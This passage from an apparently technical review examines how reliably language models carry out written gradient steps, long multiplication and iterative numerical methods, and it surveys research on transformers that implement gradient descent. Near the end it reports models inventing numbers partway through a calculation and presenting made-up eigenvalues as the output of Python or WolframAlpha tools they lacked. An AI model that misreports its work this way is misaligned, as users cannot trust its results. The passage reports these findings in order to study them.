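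| Factor of 2 left out | 1.4 | 0.25 | 2.81 |
| Errors summed but not averaged | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| New w used in the gradient for b | 1.8 | 0.26 | 1.09 |
| Target 5 copied as 6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

Only the wrong sign raises the loss. It is an easy mistake because Alasmary's error term, −(y − ŷ), begins with a minus sign and the update subtracts the gradient, so the two minus signs have to cancel. Forgetting to average does little harm with two examples, but with twenty it would make the step twenty times too long, which would often raise the loss.

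The prompt determines whether the fourth row is a mistake. If the user meant half the mean squared error, 1.4 and 0.25 are the correct new values. A request for "a gradient step on the squared error" does not specify the scaling factor, so a grader could mark a correctly computed step wrong.

In larger networks, a model can also look up the wrong value. In Alasmary's notation, W_jk is the weight to node j from node k. A model that swaps the two indices multiplies correctly but uses the wrong weight.

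Nonlinear functions are another weak point. The value of tanh(0.5) appears in textbooks and tables, so a model may recall it. After one update the model needs tanh(0.7115), which it is unlikely to have seen, so it must compute an exponential or interpolate between values it knows.

Rounding is usually harmless by comparison. If the model rounds tanh(0.5) to 0.46, w1 comes out as 0.7129 instead of 0.7115. But rounding matters more as the fit improves, because the error is the difference between the prediction and the target, which are getting closer. Suppose the target is 5 and the true prediction is 4.998. If rounding shifts the prediction by 0.001, the prediction changes by only 0.02%, but the error changes by 50%, and so does the gradient, which is proportional to the error.

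Finding which part of a calculation is wrong can save effort. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the formula and the substituted values are right, so the model only has to redo the final arithmetic.

### Counting the operations

For linear regression with n examples and d features (inputs per example), the predictions take nd multiplications and the gradient another nd. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the learning rate takes d more, so the total is 2nd + d. With 20 examples and 10 features, that is 410 multiplications.

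If each multiplication has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, all 410 are right about 66% of the time. The step also needs about 400 additions and subtractions. If those are equally reliable, the chance of a perfect step drops to 44%. To get all 410 multiplications right 99% of the time, a model could make only about one mistake per 41,000 multiplications.

Networks with several layers need more operations for each weight, because the errors must pass back through the layers. Alasmary's running example is a network with three inputs and layers of five, four and three nodes, for a total of 59 parameters. One step on a single example takes about 210 multiplications, plus 12 evaluations of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function like tanh. Even this toy network would need more than 3,000 multiplications for a batch of 20 examples.

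Many of these slips don't matter if three correct digits are enough, so the size of a model's mistakes is as important as their number.

### Multiplying without a tool

The usual written method for multiplying two k-digit numbers takes k² single-digit products, so two four-digit numbers need 16 and two nine-digit numbers need 81. The method then adds these products, each followed by the right number of zeros.

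Language models used to be very bad at multiplying long numbers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) reported that GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit multiplications right when it answered immediately. With written steps it got 77% right, but only 44% for five digits, 3% for seven and none for nine. Later that year, in an interview published by AIhub, *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled only beyond nine digits, while GPT-4o still had trouble with four.

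Even a small model can learn to multiply long numbers without written working. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, to write out the steps of a multiplication, then gradually removed those steps from the training examples. The finished model multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

General models have since improved a lot. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) describes an informal test that asks each model for seven products, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 correctly. The improvement on the hardest product is less certain. No model was marked correct on it in May 2025, but rounding in JavaScript had made the reference answer slightly wrong, so the test may have rejected correct answers. Models may also have memorised this product, which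 is a well-known curiosity.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used thousands of generated problems instead. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers with no zeros score 8 × 8 = 64, and two such five-digit numbers score 10 × 10 = 100.

GPT-4o's accuracy on typed numerals fell to 50% at a score of about 53, GPT-5.4's at 69 and Grok 4.20's at 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100, so Balter and colleagues gave it harder problems. Its accuracy began to fall only at about 360, with problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Gemini also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models, and that extra working probably accounts for much of its lead. The GPT-5.4 and Grok figures are therefore weak evidence of what those models could do with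 more working.

### Products without written steps

Some recent models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten solved examples and asked for the answer alone. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the products right and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7% and GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. The researchers could not control how each provider ran its model, so they warn against reading the figures as a ranking.

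The models also answered problems with five to seven nested operations. Qwen3.5-397B was nearly perfect at multiplication but solved only 18.9% of these, as expected of a model whose layers can handle wide calculations but not deep ones. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%, so problems of this size no longer distinguish the two abilities in every model.

The results on filler text fit less well with the idea that extra positions mainly add width. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 percentage points on multiplication and 11 on the nested problems when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer. If filler mainly made room for separate partial products, multiplication should have improved more than the nested problems. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when the experimenters prevented its positions from reading the question, so the model can't have been using those positions to work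 on the problem. Filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

### How many digits come out right

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful measurements for gradient steps. It tested models on decimals of very different sizes, with up to 15 significant digits, and counted an answer as exact only if its first 15 significant digits were right. Each model did 500 problems of each kind. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

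| Operation | Exact, minimal reasoning | Exact, high reasoning | Tokens per problem, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Mean of two to five numbers | 33.2% | 73.8% | 3,613 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 28,086 |

The prompts forbade tools, but Kreitner and colleagues could not confirm that the closed models used none, so they treat these figures as upper bounds. With maximal reasoning, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of the multiplications right using about 1,800 tokens each. Gemini 2.5 Pro used nearly 12,000 tokens each and got only 42.2% right, so a long chain of thought does not guarantee accuracy.

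Kreitner and colleagues also calculated roughly what share of the 15 digits each model got right before its first mistake. On multiplication, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning averaged 31%, or between four and five digits. That would be enough for most gradient steps, though some answers may have had no correct digits. When calculating means, GPT-5 with high reasoning averaged 96% of the digits although only 74% of its answers were exact, so most of its mistakes must have been near the end of the number. Counting only exact answers would make it look much less useful for gradient descent than it is.

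The low score for powers and roots suggests that models may also struggle with gradient steps for networks with tanh or sigmoid layers, which need exponentials. This evidence is indirect because the test used whole-number powers and roots rather than powers of e. GPT-5 again did better on partial credit, with about 79% of the digits right.

Higher precision also requires the model to write more. At GPT-5's rate for 15-digit multiplication, the 410 products in the regression example would take about 3.6 million tokens. In the compact format that Deng and colleagues used for training, a four-digit multiplication takes 46 tokens of working, so the 410 products would take about 19,000. Asking for 15 digits when four would do makes the calculation far longer and gives the model many more chances to make an error.

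GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may need less text. GPT-5.5's immediate answers to four-digit products suggest that, when the numbers are short, a model may soon be able to do each multiplication without writing out the steps.

### Large mistakes and small ones

Mistakes in long arithmetic follow patterns, and some damage a gradient much more than others. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most of the errors were of two kinds. Either the model lined up the two numbers wrongly, or it made a carrying mistake, by carrying a 1 when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

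A wrong carry near the end of a number hardly affects an update, but a wrong alignment can make one of the terms ten or a thousand times too large. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, which is probably related to how their software splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Gradient calculations mix numbers of different sizes, such as a weight of 1.8 and an update of 0.0042, so a model has many chances to misplace a decimal point.

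The carrying mistakes looked mostly independent, with the same small chance at every borderline column, which supports using the simple error formula for them. Alignment mistakes depended on the length of the numbers, so a model may repeat them whenever the numbers have the same length.

Multiplication goes wrong in other ways. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined 16,991 products from small models not trained as assistants in *Close enough?*. When small Qwen models got the last digits wrong, the digits were usually still correctly odd or even, so checking whether the answer should be odd or even would miss many of the errors. Mistakes in the higher digits tended to be off by one. Balter and colleagues looked at wrong answers from Qwen models they had fine-tuned on particular multiplication methods and found 20 cases of a missing partial product, but no dropped carries or answers of the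 wrong magnitude.

### Adding up the products

Each prediction in the regression example is a sum of 10 products, and each entry of the gradient is a sum of 20. Models can get all the products right and still add them incorrectly.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with about 10.6 million parameters that learned to split problems like 983 × 43 into 900 × 40, 900 × 3 and so on. In the traces that the researchers examined, it multiplied the digits correctly and appended the right number of zeros. But the format required it to add as many as nine terms in one line with no intermediate totals. Although it could add two numbers almost perfectly, it never got a complete multi-digit multiplication right.

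Running sums also solved the problem in research by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues, as described by the University of Chicago. After ordinary training, small transformers with 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of four-digit products right. When the researchers also trained a two-layer model to keep track of the running sum internally, it got 99% right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) directly tested sums of single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, had perfect accuracy with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. Patil and colleagues conclude that transformers can hold only a fixed number of intermediate results at once, whatever the model's size. If so, a gradient over 20 examples would be close to that limit.

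There are reasons to doubt this. Mistakes in the products can't explain the collapse, because each model got 50 sums of 12 products right, or 600 products. Their error rate must have been well under 1%, so most sums of 30 should still have been correct. The prompt also told the models to work step by step, so they didn't need to hold the products in memory. In another test, GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of four dependent operations and none of five. A drop from 100% to zero after adding one operation looks more like a problem with the set-up, such as replies that were cut off, than a limit of the model.

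A model can add each product to a written total as soon as it calculates it, so that it doesn't have to hold many products at once. Each entry of the gradient is then a recurrence of 20 steps, and the whole regression step needs about 400 additions. GPT-5 kept running totals with roughly one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 words. At that rate, all 400 additions would be right about 96% of the time. However, that test used whole numbers below 100, and the products in a real gradient usually have more digits.

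## Transformers trained to run gradient descent, and what they show

People who say that transformers can do gradient descent often cite *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). In it, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a single attention layer, given the right weights, outputs exactly what a linear model would predict after one gradient step on the examples in the prompt. They also found that small transformers learn those weights when trained on regression problems. But these networks receive numbers directly, while a language model has to read and write them as digits.

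### One attention layer as one gradient step

An attention layer uses the contents of each position in the prompt to compute three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, the layer multiplies that position's query entry by entry with the key of each position it can read, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It then adds up the values of the positions it can read, each multiplied by its position's score. Standard transformers first put the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores instead, so its output is a sum of products.

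A gradient step for linear regression is also a sum of products. With weights w, learning rate η and the halved average squared error on N examples, the updated model's prediction for a new input x_q is

new prediction = w·x_q − (η/N) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_q)

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each position in the prompt holds one example, (x_i, y_i). The last position holds the new input x_q and, in place of a target, the negative of the old prediction. The attention layer then uses its weights to compute every term in the formula.

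| Part of the attention layer | What it contains | Role in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Key of example i | x_i | The input in the gradient |
| Query of the last position | x_q | The input to predict for |
| Value of example i | w·x_i − y_i | The error on example i |
| Scaling of the output | η/N | The learning rate, averaged over the examples |
| Old content of the last position | −w·x_q | Minus the old prediction |

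The layer adds its output to the old content, which gives minus the new prediction, and a final multiplication by −1 corrects the sign.

The straight-line example from the previous section shows the calculation. The points were (1, 3) and (2, 5), with w = 1 and b = 0. If every input also contains a constant 1, b becomes a second weight. This loss is halved, so the learning rate has to be 0.2 instead of 0.1. For a new input of 3, the two scores are 1 × 3 + 1 = 4 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, and the values are the errors, −2 and −3. The weighted sum is 4 × (−2) + 7 × (−3) = −29, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −2.9. The last position started at −3, so it ends at −5.9 and the prediction is 5.9. The updated line gives the same answer, since 1.8 × 3 + 0.5 = 5.9.

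The layer changes the data instead of the line's weights, so the new weights, 1.8 and 0.5, appear nowhere in this calculation. It also lowers the two targets from 3 and 5 to 1.7 and 2.9. The old line's errors on these lowered targets are −0.7 and −0.9, the same as the new line's errors on the real targets. A second layer with the same weights as the first can therefore take the second step, and K layers can take K steps.

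The starting weights and the learning rate are part of the layer's parameters, so a user can't change the learning rate through the prompt. The scaling also depends on N, the number of examples, so the layer is exactly right for only one value of N.

### What training finds

von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as the constructed one, and after a simple rescaling their weights matched it too. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and real gradient descent got worse in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best that a single linear attention layer can do on such problems.

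Networks with two or five layers outperformed the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They behaved like GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step to correct for uneven curvature. GD++ closely matched the five-layer networks only after the researchers fitted a separate learning rate and correction for each layer. Networks with softmax and the other standard components matched gradient descent less closely.

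This isn't surprising, since the training rewarded accurate predictions and gradient descent was only one way to get them. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a two-layer network that fits a straight line by calculating the exact least-squares solution, with no gradient steps. The rescaling between layers performs the division. In one experiment, a network trained to output least-squares predictions used this method.

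A method that predicts better than a gradient step gives the wrong answer if the goal is to find the result of that step. In the straight-line example, one step predicts 5.9 for an input of 3, while the line that fits both points predicts 7. Training a network to predict well pushes its output towards 7.

### Writing out successive weights

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a task closer to a written gradient step, in which the network has to output the weights themselves. The network has a single layer of linear attention and receives n examples with d inputs each, generated from random true weights without noise. One more position contains the current estimate of the weights, which starts at zero.

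Huang and colleagues prove that if the network has to answer immediately, the best it can do is again one gradient step, with a learning rate of n/(n + d + 1) for n examples and d weights. One step recovers the true weights only if there are very many examples. With few examples, the inputs overlap by chance, so the gradient for one weight picks up part of the effect of the others. With loss defined as half the squared distance from the true weights, their formula gives an expected loss of about 1.8 for 10 weights and 20 examples, compared with 5 for guessing zero for every weight.

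With a chain of thought, the same layer can write an estimate, read it back and improve it. The score between the current estimate w and example i is w·x_i − y_i, the prediction error, and the value is −ηx_i. Adding up the products, dividing by n and adding the old estimate gives

new w = w − (η/n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

which is one gradient step. The scores for all earlier estimates are zero, so the layer ignores them and uses only the latest one. The network works much like the iteration heads described earlier. The number of steps needed for an accurate answer grows only with the logarithm of d.

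Huang and colleagues trained the network on sequences of weights from real gradient descent, always with the same learning rate. The target at each step was the next set of weights, except at the last step, where it was the true weights. They prove that training finds a nearly perfect solution if the parameters start in a certain convenient pattern.

During training the network reads correct earlier weights, but in use it reads its own, so errors could accumulate, even exponentially. Huang and colleagues prove that the errors stay under control. This also holds for inputs distributed differently from those in training, as long as the learning rate times the curvature stays safely between 0 and 2. An error in ordinary gradient descent fades under the same condition.

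The experiments used 10 weights, 20 examples and a learning rate of 0.4. Training led to the predicted pattern of parameters after 750 rounds of 1,000 problems each, even when it began from a random start. The loss was close to zero with 10 written steps and kept falling as the number of steps rose to 40.

Later work on the same task also finds variants of the ordinary gradient-descent step. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) and *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), each written step multiplies the gradient by a matrix instead of a single learning rate. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports that training can also lead to the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous update to each new one. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via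 Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends this work to logistic regression and softmax attention, with a method that divides the gradient by its length.

### Networks of several layers

The examples so far update a linear model. If the model being updated is a neural network, each step needs a forward pass through its layers to get the prediction and a backward pass (backpropagation) to get the gradients. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs a transformer with 2L layers that approximates L gradient steps on a two-layer network. Approximation is riskier here than in linear regression because a neural network's loss can have many valleys instead of one, so a slight error at each step can lead to very different weights.

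*In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the construction to N-layer networks. Simulating L steps of gradient descent requires (2N + 4)L transformer layers, so ten steps require 100 layers for a three-layer network and 160 for a six-layer one. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, with networks of three, four and six layers, the simulated training performed as well as direct training.

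Chen, Ganti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent* that a one-layer transformer can approximate the training of an N-layer network for any number of gradient steps. The transformer writes out the intermediate results and reuses its single layer for each written step, so it doesn't need more layers. The general theorems on chain of thought also rely on written steps in place of extra layers.

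Their construction also masks attention at each written step, so that it can read only the tokens needed for the current part of the forward or backward pass. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the gradient for w1 needs the input, the error, w2 and the output of the first layer, but nothing from earlier updates. Earlier constructions have to carry all the information through every layer in case a later update needs it. Chen, Ganti and colleagues prove that the mask reduces computation by a factor proportional to N compared with the construction by Wu, Su and colleagues.

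The mask picks out the numbers for each multiplication, whereas a general language model has to find the right weight, input and error itself among hundreds of similar numbers in its own text. Rahmani's Code World Model was good at updating variables but often lost its place in the program, and a model writing out a long gradient calculation could make the same kind of mistake at many points.

### From number vectors to digits

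The experiment by Huang and colleagues uses 20 examples with 10 inputs each, the same size as the regression example in the previous section. One step needs 410 multiplications, and 40 steps need more than 16,000. Their network gets all of these almost exactly right because it never has to learn multiplication. Each position contains the actual numbers, and an attention layer multiplies numbers as part of its normal operation, using the computer's own arithmetic. After training, the network is in effect a short program for gradient descent.

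A language model can't use this shortcut because the lists of numbers that represent its tokens aren't proportional to the values they stand for. Multiplying the list for "1.8" by the list for "3" doesn't give 5.4, so the model must have learned to multiply, and it makes errors at the rates described in the previous section. It then has to write each new weight digit by digit, while the network in the experiment outputs all ten weights at once.

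The trained network's errors are small inaccuracies in a list of numbers, and later steps shrink them. A language model's mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a miscopied target, can be much larger or affect every later step.

Making the input even slightly more like ordinary text makes the task harder. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a network that received each input and its target in separate positions. It needed two layers to do one gradient step, because the first had to join each input to its target, and training took about ten times as long. They couldn't train it with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there.

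Someone could train a transformer on gradient steps written in digits, and nothing in the theory implies that it would fail, but it would still be a specialist. The networks in these experiments were trained on one type of problem in one fixed format, with the learning rate built in, whereas a general assistant has to get the loss, the learning rate and the starting weights from the user's description.

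### Do language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

A stronger claim is that ordinary language models do gradient descent whenever they learn from examples in a prompt. von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models might work similarly, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of it. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, went further and described GPT models as computing "meta-gradients" from the examples and applying them to themselves, as if they were being fine-tuned on those examples.

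Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that attention and a weight update have a similar form. A gradient step changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of terms, each an error times an input. Linear attention sums values times keys, so its output can also be written as the effect of a change in weights. This works for any values and keys, including random ones. The change is a gradient step only if the values are errors on some loss, which the similarity in form can't establish.

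Dai and colleagues therefore also measured how examples in the prompt changed the internal activity of GPT models on real language tasks, and compared this with the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. The two sets of changes were more similar than expected by chance.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated this comparison and added an untrained model as a control. An untrained model can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. On a scale where 1 means the two changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five datasets. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained model scored higher (0.22 to 0.15), mostly because of one dataset. Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original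 measure, which could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

Deutch and colleagues point out that information in a forward pass only moves up through the layers, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers above it, because the error comes back through them. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second. *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm* (2024) also argues for a layer-by-layer version. This version is more plausible than the original, but similarities this low are weak support for it.

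In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that researchers have mixed up two claims. The first is that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent on a given task. The second is that ordinary training on text produces weights that do. Evidence for the first claim, such as the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, doesn't establish the second.

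Part of their case is that the weights of real models don't resemble those in the construction. More than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, but real models such as LLaMA have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices need not be mostly zeros.

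The effect of example order is better evidence. Gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues put eight examples in different orders in prompts for LLaMA 7B, its output changed considerably, and more than the output of models fine-tuned with order-dependent methods, such as taking a step after each example. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, though not a rough resemblance.

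Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples and compared the results with in-context learning. The two methods favoured different words, and in-context learning was usually more accurate. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave 42% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%, comparable to in-context learning with only a few examples.

A model that learned only from the errors on a few examples could hardly do so well. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the task and relies on what it already knows. For instance, it may use a few film reviews marked positive or negative mainly to identify the task as judging sentiment. This fits the other main account reviewed in *Context Collapse*, in which the model uses the examples to infer its task.

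The comparison does not rule out that a language model might contain a small internal model and use gradient descent to update only that. Shen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning parts of single layers and again found no match, but they could not search every possible part of the network. Their models, and those Deutch and colleagues used, are now several years old, so the question remains open for current models.

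Even if the strongest version were true, it would be little evidence that models can carry out gradient steps in writing. An internal update of this kind would adjust the model's next prediction, using a loss and a learning rate that no user chose. A model may be able to make such updates without being able to write them out, just as people can catch a ball without being able to write down its trajectory. The transformer architecture permits the computation, and training can produce it when the numbers are supplied in the right form, but how reliably a deployed model can do a specified update in words has to be measured directly.

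## What tests of gradients and iterative numerical methods have found

Nobody seems to have published a direct test in which researchers give a current reasoning model some parameters, a few data points and a learning rate, ask it to write out one gradient step, and grade the numbers. The nearest experiments either score something other than the step itself, such as the final loss, or use a different calculation with similar arithmetic. None includes a model released after December 2025. The evidence on gradient steps is therefore indirect, but it suggests which parts of the calculation are likely to go wrong.

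### Models told to run gradient descent

In the closest test, from *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, Guo and Tsai (2023) told GPT-3.5 to work out a loss function from sample data, calculate its gradient and update the parameters with a given learning rate. The problems had 3 to 48 parameters, and each run had ten updates. The model wrote out its reasoning as it went. Some of the experiments also used GPT-4.

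Guo and Tsai did not grade the gradients or the new parameters. They compared the model's final loss with that of a reference solution, using

(model's loss − reference loss) / reference loss

and averaged the result over five runs. For gradient descent the average stayed close to zero, and they concluded that the model performed nearly as well as the real algorithm.

An average like this can hide large mistakes, because a run that ends 30% too high cancels out one that ends 30% too low. Guo and Tsai also left out extreme results so that a few bad runs would not distort the average, but those are the runs where a badly wrong step would show up.

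On problems with six parameters, the models finished with a lower loss than the reference. A model that carried out the reference algorithm exactly would have matched that loss, so the models must have done something different. In the two-weight example worked through earlier, leaving out the slope of tanh also gave a lower loss than the correct step. When Guo and Tsai had GPT-4 repeat each update five times and kept the most common answer, its results became more consistent and it clearly beat the reference on the six-parameter problems, which is good optimization but poor evidence that it followed the algorithm exactly.

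A language model can lower a loss without a gradient. In *SAS-Prompt*, Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro only the value of an unknown function at each point it tried, and asked for the next point with a one-sentence explanation. They used two standard test functions, each with two and with eight variables, and ran each of the four versions 50 times for 100 steps. Gemini's average final value was lower than gradient descent's on all four. On the two-variable Rastrigin function, for example, Gemini went from an average of 44.1 to 9.0, while gradient descent reached 24.4. These functions have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck, so a method that jumps around has an advantage.

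In *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024), a language model reads a batch of examples, the predictions and the correct answers, then writes new parameters directly. Splitting this into a "gradient" call and an "update" call usually gave worse results than using one call. The success of such systems is not evidence that a model can calculate a derivative.

### Matrix products and determinants

For linear regression, a gradient step requires two matrix-vector products, one for the predictions and one for the gradient. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026) tested matrix-vector multiplication on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without tools. The matrices had integer entries and ranged from 3×3 to 5×5. Accuracy was close to perfect at every size, for both matrix-vector and matrix-matrix products.

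Multiplying two 5×5 matrices takes 125 multiplications. A regression step with five weights and five examples takes 55, so these models could probably do one if the numbers were simple. This is the most encouraging evidence about a written gradient step, but it covers only small cases. The earlier regression example, with 10 weights and 20 examples, needs 410 multiplications, and real gradients mix decimals of different sizes. Each model also did just 20 problems per operation at each size, so a model that fails one problem in ten could still get a perfect score.

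The format of the numbers in the prompt can also affect scores. GPT-4o's score on 5×5 problems fell from 63% to between 50% and 54% when the prompt gave the matrices as plain lists or tables instead of in LaTeX.

Determinants were much harder. A determinant is a number calculated from a square matrix, and the usual way to work it out by hand is to break it down into smaller determinants with alternating signs. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on 3×3 matrices. On 5×5 matrices, the best four got at least 74% right, but the weakest four got 12% or less.

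The amount of multiplication can't explain this gap by itself. A 5×5 determinant takes 205 multiplications by the usual method, not many more than the 125 in a matrix product. But the entries of a matrix product can be calculated independently, whereas each step of a determinant uses earlier results, and the numbers get larger along the way. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to limited working memory. However, the demand on memory, the size of the numbers and the length of the calculation all grow with the matrix, so their effects are difficult to separate. The gradient of a network with several layers also involves long products, in which a single wrong sign reverses the sign of the result.

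The models almost completely failed to find the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which requires computing a determinant and then searching for the roots of a polynomial. DeepSeek-V3 solved 3 of 30. In all, 205 responses contained the right equation and a remark that the calculation was complex, followed by made-up values presented as the output of Python, NumPy or WolframAlpha, none of which the models had access to.

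### Guessed numbers in a correct procedure

A model can also invent a number in the middle of an otherwise correct procedure. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 textbook algorithms as numbered instructions and told the models to write out every step. GPT-4 got every problem right for 26 of the algorithms, including sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. It got none right for the other four, which involve heavier arithmetic on decimals, even though answers within 0.1 of the correct value would have counted.

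One of those four was least-squares regression, which needs the same kind of sums of products as a gradient. GPT-4 followed the instructions in order, but when a line called for a long calculation, it wrote down a plausible number and continued as if it were correct, using only a few tokens for a calculation that needs many. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was bad at multiplication, so the zero does not indicate how current models would perform.

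Some tests practically force a model to guess. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, gave six models 100 questions that lead to equations with no direct formula for the answer. One example is Kepler's equation for the position of a satellite:

E − e sin E = M

Here e describes the shape of the orbit, M increases steadily with time, and E is the unknown. Newton's method solves such equations by repeating

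new x = x − f(x) / f′(x)

where f is the left side minus the right side and f′ is its derivative. Like a gradient step, this requires a derivative at the current value, a multiplication or division, and a subtraction.

In one question, e and M are both 0.6. Starting from E = 1, the first Newton step gives 1.155 and the second gives 1.147, which is correct to three decimal places. Two written steps would have been enough, but the prompt included the instruction to "provide the numerical answer directly".

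The mean relative error ranged from 0.765 to 1.262, which means that, on average, the answers were off by about as much as the correct value. When the models supplied only the equation and a starting guess, and a program did the Newton steps, the error fell to between 0.225 and 0.301.

No condition required written steps, so these figures don't measure how well a model can iterate in writing. A few extreme answers can also dominate a mean like this. One answer 50 times too large adds about 0.5 to the average over 100 questions. With the solver, the program did all the arithmetic, so the remaining error probably came from wrong equations or starting guesses.

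The gain was largest in electronics, where the solver reduced the error by 93%. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute this to the exponential in the diode equation, which magnifies small mistakes. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the question they quote, which asks for the voltage across a silicon diode. The answer is 0.696 volts, so the textbook value of 0.7 volts would be within 1%.

### Power grids: written iterations and easy constraints

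*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested models on the Gauss-Seidel method, an iterative method, and let them write out their work. The problem was a grid with one generator and two loads. The method updates the voltage at each load in turn, using the newest value for the other, until the voltages stop changing. It is a recurrence with complex numbers as its state. The models then had to use the voltages to calculate the power that the generator must supply.

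The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain description of the problem. Its answers were within 5% of the right answer in 54% of cases and within 1% in only 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were within 5% in 38% of cases, whatever the prompt. GPT-3.5's were off by more than 20% in at least 90% of cases.

Asking for a table of iterations had no consistent effect. In the main test, Gemini's share of answers within 5% fell from 54% to 16% when the prompt spelled out the procedure and required such a table. In a second test with 100 new cases, a prompt that asked for the iterations gave Gemini its best result, 53%. Each case ran only once per prompt, and the replies involved some randomness.

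A single mistake in this method should have little effect on the final values, because later updates move them back towards the voltages that satisfy the equations. The same is true of gradient descent with a suitable learning rate. Large final errors therefore suggest a mistake in the set-up, a mistake in the last calculation, or too few iterations actually carried out.

If models skipped the iterations and just added up the two loads, that would explain some of the results. The generator has to supply those loads plus whatever the lines lose. For values in the middle of the paper's ranges, the losses make up about 4% of the real power but 27% of the reactive power, which is the part that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Adding up the loads would therefore usually give an answer within 5% for real power but more than 20% off for reactive power, which Chen and colleagues asked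 for in 21 of the 50 cases.

When the prompt spelled out the procedure, Claude's answers looked much like what the shortcut would produce. They were off by more than 20% on all 21 reactive-power cases but within 5% on 19 of the other 29. Chen and colleagues graded only the final figure, so whether Claude took the shortcut is unknown.

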